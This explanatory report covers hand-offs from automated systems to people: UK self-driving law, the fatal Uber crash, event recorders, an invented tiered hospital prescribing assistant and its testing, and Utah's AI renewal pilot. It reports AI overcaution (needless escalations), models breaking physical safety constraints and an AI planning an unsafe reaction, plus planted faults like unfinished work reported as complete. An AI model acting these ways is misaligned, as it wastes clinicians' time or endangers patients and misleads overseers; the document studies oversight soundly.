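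The Act also sets requirements for transition demands. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. Throughout that period, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and it must be able to deal with a user who does not respond. The Act does not specify the period in seconds. BSI's definition of a fallback user suggests basing it on the activities that the feature permits, so that, for example, a user who may watch a film gets longer than one who must keep looking ahead.

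The user's immunity ends when the transition period does, even if they have not touched the controls. A user who keeps watching a film instead of responding to a demand could face prosecution as a driver if the car then stops in a live lane. The prosecution would still have to prove an offence, and a driver who loses consciousness without warning or fault is generally not guilty under English law.

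An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove whether the software or the user failed. The 2024 scheme is not yet fully working, and in 2025 the government said it was aiming for the second half of 2027.

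### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In the best-known prosecution of a person in an automated car, the car did not issue a takeover request in time for the driver to respond. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was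 about 3.5 metres away from her.

No driver could have responded to that alert. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road whether or not an alert sounded, and the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

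A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The case is useful mainly as a warning about supervision. One person bore the blame in the criminal case, although investigators had also found failures in the company's design and management. We can infer little from the case about how a court would treat the user of a Level 3 car, who is allowed to look away.

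### Is it fair to blame the nearest person?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that a human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the easiest person to blame because they were closest to the accident, even if the system left them little control. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447.

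Her argument is persuasive about how blame can shift, but a few prominent accidents cannot show how often it falls on the wrong person. Vasquez's case also fits the argument imperfectly, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch, so she was partly at fault. Her prosecution seems less unfair than the fact that her fault displaced the company's in the criminal courts.

There is a good reply to Elish in the case of takeover requests. Someone who uses a Level 3 feature does not have to watch the road, and in return accepts a duty to respond. If the warning is hard to miss and gives even slow responders enough time, it is fair to hold the driver to that duty. Other road users also need drivers to have this duty, because a driver who could ignore every request without consequence would have little reason to stay awake.

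The duty to take over is unfair when the driver had no reasonable chance to meet it. A useful test is whether a careful driver, doing only what the feature permitted and receiving the same warning, would have taken over safely. This protects a user who gets two seconds' notice, or who responds at once but cannot yet steer steadily, but not one who climbs into the back seat.

Drivers who respond promptly should not be worse off than those who respond late. If responsibility passes at the moment of takeover, a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds becomes responsible seven seconds earlier than one who waits the full ten. Courts should therefore also consider the situation the driver took over. A driver who takes control of a car already heading for a barrier should not be blamed for the system's driving in the last few seconds before the takeover.

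More than one party can be at fault. Suppose a user sleeps through a proper demand to take over, and the car then stops in a live lane despite an empty hard shoulder beside it. The user is responsible for failing to respond, and the manufacturer for where the car stopped. Excusing the manufacturer because the user did not respond would weaken the reason for requiring a fallback.

### What records would settle a dispute?

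Each of these judgements depends on evidence about a few seconds that the people involved may remember badly. Regulation 157 requires a recorder for interactions between the driver and the system, but the minimum data it must record are much more useful for answering some questions than others.

| Disputed question | Useful record | Does Regulation 157's minimum list cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in control? | Each activation and deactivation, and how it happened | Yes |
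| When and why did the car ask? | Start of the demand and its reason | Yes |
| Was the warning adequate? | Time and form of each signal, including escalation | No |
| Was the driver ready? | The signs of availability and attention that the car measured | Only whether unavailability or absence caused a demand |
| Did the car resist the driver? | The driver's inputs and any that the system suppressed | Suppression, and inputs that ended automatic control or caused a demand |
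| Did the fallback work? | Start of the manoeuvre, path, speed and stopping place | Only the start |
| Which software was running? | Version at the time of each event | Yes |

The United Nations text allows the recorder's clock to be off by up to one second either way. That is accurate enough to show that a driver had about 10 seconds, but not that a crash happened half a second after the driver took over. The record must still preserve the order of events that have the same timestamp.

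GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal for Global Technical Regulation 26 to require visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. This would have covered the whole 5.6 seconds between the first detection of Herzberg and the impact, but it might miss the start of an ordinary takeover request. If a car crashes 12 seconds after the request, the images begin five seconds after the request, so they cannot show whether the driver noticed the first warning. Recording should start shortly before the request and continue until the car has stopped or the driver has been in steady control for some time.

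A camera pointed at the driver raises privacy concerns. To reduce them, the car could overwrite the images continuously and save them only after a demand, an automatic stop or a crash. However, records can also be deleted too soon. Regulation 157 allows a full recorder to delete its oldest entries first, and UN experts have been considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which they equate with six months of use. A driver who contests a fine eight months later might find that the evidence has been deleted.

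The record must also be available to someone other than the manufacturer, which may be the driver's opponent in a legal dispute. Regulation 157 requires the data to be protected against manipulation and readable through a standard connection, even after a crash of a specified severity, but it leaves national law to determine who can access the data. A driver accused of ignoring a demand to take over should have a right to the complete record, including any entries that show the system was at fault.

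## What does a complete hand-off scheme look like, and how is it tested?

The United Nations' lane-keeping rules set out the trigger, the warning, the ten seconds the driver has to take over and the automatic stop in one document. A hospital has no equivalent document to copy, so it must assemble these parts itself. The scheme below and its numbers are invented. In it, an AI assistant helps a large hospital order medicines at one of four autonomy tiers, depending on the drug and the patient.

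| | Tier 1: advises | Tier 2: drafts for approval | Tier 3: orders within limits | Tier 4: acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Suggests new treatments; a doctor writes the order | Drafts dose changes for high-risk drugs, such as insulin | Renews and adjusts other drugs within limits a doctor has set | Renews vitamins and skin creams already on the chart |
| Triggers | Missing test results, or a patient outside its operational design domain | Every order (fixed gate) | Dose outside the limits, allergy or interaction alert, or too much uncertainty | Allergy alert or too much uncertainty |
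| Who is called | The doctor who asked | Review desk, then duty doctor | Review desk, then duty doctor | Review desk |
| Response window | None, as the doctor is already deciding | 15 minutes if urgent, otherwise two hours | Until one hour before the next dose | Until the end of the shift |
| Fallback | Withholds the suggestion and displays the reason | Leaves the draft unsent and calls the duty doctor | Keeps the old dose and calls the duty doctor | Lets the order lapse and lists it for the morning round |
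| Restart rule | The missing results arrive, or a doctor decides without them | A person signs the draft after the assistant rechecks the chart | A pharmacist clears the case; after three alerts with one cause, the medication safety officer does | The medication safety officer clears any repeated alert |

Prescribing pharmacists staff the review desk. The fallbacks differ because an unanswered hand-off does more harm at some tiers than at others. At Tier 4, the assistant can stop, because a patient can miss a day of vitamins. At Tier 3, stopping could leave someone without an antibiotic, so the old dose stays in place. But if the alert is about the old dose, the assistant withholds that dose and calls the duty doctor at once.

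The Tier 3 window closes an hour early so the duty doctor still has time to act. If the next dose is due within the hour, the assistant calls the desk and the doctor together.

The hospital also keeps emergency and intensive-care patients at Tier 1, whatever the drug. It takes this rule from *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026), a design for hospital AI agents that requires human oversight of every task in those departments, and whenever an agent is involved in giving a patient medication. In the invented hospital, nurses still give every dose, so a person sees even a Tier 4 order before the patient gets the drug. The nurse is a useful extra check, but may assume somebody has already reviewed the order.

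### How much work does the scheme create?

Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 orders a day at Tiers 2 to 4. Fixed gates send 3% of them to a person, guardrails send 1%, and uncertainty triggers send 4%, with no overlap. That makes 160 reviews a day, which take 16 staff-hours at six minutes each.

Then the laboratory changes how it reports kidney function, and audits show that the assistant's antibiotic doses are getting worse. The hospital demotes that class of orders from Tier 3 to Tier 2. The class makes up 15% of all orders, or 300 a day. Pharmacists were already reviewing 8% of them (24) and now review them all, which adds 276 reviews a day. The daily total rises to 436 reviews, which take about 44 staff-hours.

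After the demotion, waiting times grow much faster than the workload. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, the average wait with two pharmacists on duty would rise from 45 seconds to 28 minutes. Urgent requests have a 15-minute window, so many would expire unless the pharmacists always took them first. A third pharmacist would cut the average wait to under two minutes but would add 24 staffed hours a day. Real orders bunch around ward rounds, so the desk would need even more staff at those times.

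The hospital therefore has to choose between calling in reserve staff and returning the class to manual ordering. If a doctor needs four minutes to write an antibiotic order, 300 orders take 20 hours a day, or 12 minutes for each of 100 doctors. The review desk's load would fall to 136 reviews, or just under 14 hours, because the 24 antibiotic orders it used to check would leave the queue too.

Manual ordering takes less time in total, about 34 hours compared with 44. But it takes up doctors' time instead of pharmacists', and doctors who have not calculated these doses for months may make more mistakes. The allergy and interaction alerts should therefore stay on for handwritten orders.

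Reserve staff make more sense if the hospital expects to fix the fault within days. For a longer demotion, manual ordering is better, provided the assistant keeps running in shadow mode. The hospital can then compare the assistant's drafts with the doctors' orders and judge when the assistant is fit to resume.

The hospital should make this choice before it promotes the class, because a demotion will send the work back at short notice.

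### The same entries in other fields

| | Advice service on welfare benefits | Payments agent | Automated vehicle (SAE Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Explains which benefits a person may claim | Pays known suppliers up to a limit | Drives on motorways |
| Triggers | Conflicting facts, or a rule it does not cover | New bank account, large sum or daily limit reached | End of the motorway, system fault or driver unavailable |
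| Who is called | A named adviser | A finance manager, then a deputy | The person in the driver's seat |
| Response window | One working day, or less if a claim deadline is near | Until the payment is due | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure |
| Fallback | Gives no assessment, and states the deadline and a phone number | Holds the payment | Stops with hazard lights on |
| Restart rule | The adviser answers the question | The manager confirms the account with the supplier | The driver restarts the engine |

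The window and the fallback vary most between fields, and they also determine which tests are practical. A company can leave a test invoice unanswered on any working day with almost no risk, but a carmaker has to stage an unanswered takeover request on a closed track or in a simulator.

### Planted cases

Testing can start before the assistant orders anything. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, calls for simulation and shadow trials before such systems enter hospitals.

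After that, the hospital can plant orders for fictitious patients. Wu and colleagues require three kinds of test case before any rule in ClinGuard can block an action. For a penicillin allergy alert, they might look like this:

- The alert must fire on a penicillin order for a patient with a recorded allergy.
- It must not fire on the same order for a patient without one.
- It must abstain, and pass the case to a person, if two records disagree about the allergy.

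Tests should include harmless cases as well as dangerous ones, because dangerous cases alone can't show how often a system raises false alarms. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks on a group of AI agents. Its developers had not tried it on harmless messages, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An ordering assistant that handed over every order would also catch every planted error, but staff would have to spend 200 hours a day on review.

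To show that the alert misses fewer than 1% of errors, testers need to plant about 300 errors and the alert must catch them all. The pharmacy's dispensing system must reject every order for a fictitious patient, or a test order could send a real drug to a ward.

Planted cases can also test the reviewers. Bara proposes inserting known errors into the work people check and measuring how many they find. Adding two wrong drafts a day to the review queue would give the hospital 60 results in a month and take 12 extra minutes of work a day. If the pharmacists catch 48 of the 60, their true detection rate is probably between 68% and 88%. The pharmacists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. Bara concedes that teams under pressure, which need these tests most, may drop them first.

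### Drills, silence and surges

In an unannounced drill, the hospital sends a realistic request at an awkward time, such as 3 am or a shift change, and records how long the pharmacist takes and what they decide. A supervisor must be able to cancel a drill during a real emergency, but the hospital should count the cancellations, or it will measure only how staff respond on quiet nights.

To test the fallback, the hospital tells the desk to ignore a request. The assistant should call the duty doctor at the right minute, leave the dose unchanged and log that nobody answered. In the next test, the duty doctor ignores the request too. ClinGuard's procedure for moving patients to nursing facilities is similar. If a facility doesn't acknowledge a referral within four hours, the software calls a case manager. A thorough test would also leave the request to the case manager unanswered.

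The hospital should also disconnect the equipment on purpose. ClinGuard authorises no action if it cannot verify its rules or write to its log. Wu and colleagues point out that this protects against unauthorised actions but makes hospital work depend on the checker staying online. In the invented hospital, such an outage would stop 2,000 orders a day. The test should check whether wards can switch to manual ordering before patients miss doses.

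To test a surge, the hospital can replay a busy day at three times its normal speed, or rerun an ordinary day with one class demoted. Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard with a compressed day that peaked at nursing shift changes. ClinGuard completed 198 transactions in 12 minutes without a failure, and the checks took about a tenth of a second each. This is good evidence about the software, but no people took part in the test. If each review took six minutes, staff would need almost 20 hours to review all 198.

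### What should the tests measure?

| Failure | Measure | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hand-off | Share of cases needing a person that the system kept | Planted cases, and random audits of orders nobody reviewed |
| Needless hand-off | Share of hand-offs that the reviewer judges unnecessary | Reviewers' verdicts, with a second opinion on a sample |
| Slow response | Share of requests without a decision when the window closes | Live logs and drills, including requests that nobody ever answered |
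| Failed fallback | Share of unanswered requests in which the fallback did not finish correctly and in time | Deliberately ignored requests |

Missed hand-offs are the hardest to count because nobody reviews the orders the assistant doesn't hand off. Auditing 2% of those 1,840 orders adds 3.7 staff-hours a day to the original 16.

Trinh and colleagues combine the first two measures in one score for AI agents that can ask a person for help. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap in its information, and *recall* is the share of the gaps it asks about. Their score, Ask-F1, is

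Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is useful for ranking agents, but a hospital should report its two parts separately. Suppose 100 orders a day need a person. One assistant has a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%, so it misses 10 orders and makes 90 needless requests. Another has a recall of 50% and a precision of 90%, so it misses 50 and makes about six needless requests. Both score 0.64, although the second leaves five times as many risky orders without review.

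*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* prefers a system with 99% accuracy on 20% of tasks to one with 80% accuracy on 80% of them. With 2,000 orders, the first system would make four errors and the second would make 320. But the first would also send 1,600 orders to people, which would take 160 staff-hours to review. With that much review, the hospital would do better to keep ordering most drugs manually and use the assistant only for the orders it handles well.

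A person can respond within the window and still be too late if the system sent the request too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When a question went beyond the AI's abilities and an employee took over, customers' ratings were about the same as when an employee had handled the whole chat, although the chat took longer. Once the customer's mood had worsened, taking over helped much less. Employees who stepped in before the algorithm called them could resolve the problem and repair some of the damage. Hospitals should measure both the time from the first warning sign to the request and the time from the request to the response.

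The hospital has to repeat these tests when it changes the AI model. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models differ substantially in how readily they hand decisions to people. Some overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and the direction of the error also varies by subject. A threshold that suits one model may therefore cause too many or too few hand-offs with the next.

### Results from Utah

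The closest real counterpart to the hospital scheme is a pilot in Utah, where an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah pilot has fixed rules for when the AI can act alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The AI passes uncertain cases to doctors. Doctors also review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class alone.

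TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

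| | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | Doctor saw no need for this |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 |
| AI recommended renewal | 65 | 655 |

If the left-hand column represents the cases that needed a doctor, the AI handed over about 75% of them. This is a rough measure, because a doctor who wants another blood test may not think the renewal is dangerous. The doctors also saw the AI's recommendation before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

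The state's AI office welcomed overcaution in a new system, which is reasonable, but overcaution creates more review work. At Utah's escalation rate, the hypothetical hospital would have 560 hand-offs a day instead of 160, and would need 56 staff-hours to review them. The two settings differ too much for Utah's rate to predict a hospital's, but the 8% in the example may be too low.

The missed hand-offs matter more once doctors stop reviewing a class of recommendations. At a rate of 9%, the first 250 recommendations would include about 22 on which the doctor wanted more information, so completing 250 reviews is not enough for promotion. The state also needs to limit the number of such cases, with a lower limit for serious errors.

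In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require clinical judgement. The state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. Their review protects patients, but it also means that phase's results cannot show how safely the AI works without review. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after adoption with less scrutiny than before. Rerunning the planted cases after every change would partly guard against this.

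### How much testing have published schemes had?

Schemes often present targets and results in the same confident tone. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) avoids this by labelling important figures as guaranteed by the design, reasoned, targeted or measured. It labels no figure as measured. Repairing faults in under a minute and preventing more than 85% of incidents are targets, and the book recommends pilots before wider use.

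The same distinction is useful for the other schemes:

| Scheme | Measured | Still a design claim |
|---|---|---|
| HAIF, by Bara | No field results | Better estimates and fewer defects |
| ClinGuard, by Wu and colleagues | Planted faults caught; speed of the software | Benefit to patients; less work for staff |
| *Safe-SDL* | AI models' failures on other researchers' safety tests | How often its own checks stop dangerous commands |
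| ARC, by Eide and Holt | AI models' failures on a Google DeepMind test | Its thresholds for hours, interventions and fallbacks |
| Utah's pilot | Doctors' agreement with the AI | Safety without a doctor's review |

Bara demonstrates HAIF with an imagined software team of six. A reviewer catches code that passes its tests but breaks a business rule. A sample check misses a faulty test, so the team raises the sample from 15% to 25%. The example makes the procedure easy to follow, but it doesn't test whether the procedure works, because Bara chose the outcome.

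ClinGuard has the most detailed test results of the four frameworks in the table. Its overall catch rates were 91.1% and 87.4%, but the rate varied widely by fault type. On the larger set, it caught at least 99% of four types, including invented policies and unfinished work reported as complete, and 56.5% of the fifth, a missing prerequisite. That last rate is low partly because the original proposals already lacked a required form, so the check often raised an alarm before anyone inserted the fault, and the test did not count those alarms as catches.

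In its load test, ClinGuard escalated or vetoed all 674 transactions, partly because of the missing forms. Only about a fifth of them had a violation serious enough for a hard block. Four of the five individual checks raised no false alarms on 200 unaltered proposals. Three of these raised no alarms at all, and the fourth raised two, both correct. The rate of needless hand-offs when records are complete is still unknown.

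Wu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan a randomised trial at Duke Health in North Carolina. Hospital units would switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly chosen times, and the trial would measure delays and repeated work. Each unit would begin in shadow mode and then require human approval for every outward-facing action. The trial would therefore not test the highest tier, in which ClinGuard lets an agent act alone. Three of the five authors are named as inventors on a pending patent for such systems, so an independent trial would be valuable.

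*Safe-SDL* defines some of the right measures, including the share of safe operations wrongly flagged and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it. In its main example, an AI planned to add a catalyst to a reaction all at once. A simulation predicted a spike to 300°C, the software rejected the command, and the AI instead planned a drop-by-drop addition over 30 minutes. The example shows how the mechanism works, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a single success.

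Both *Safe-SDL* and ARC rely on evidence that AI models make unsafe choices. Eide and Holt cite a test in which every leading model broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time. The models they name, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Such results are a good argument for outside checks, but they do not show that a particular set of checks works. To show that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the scheme and count the harm prevented, the good work blocked and the hours people spent on review.
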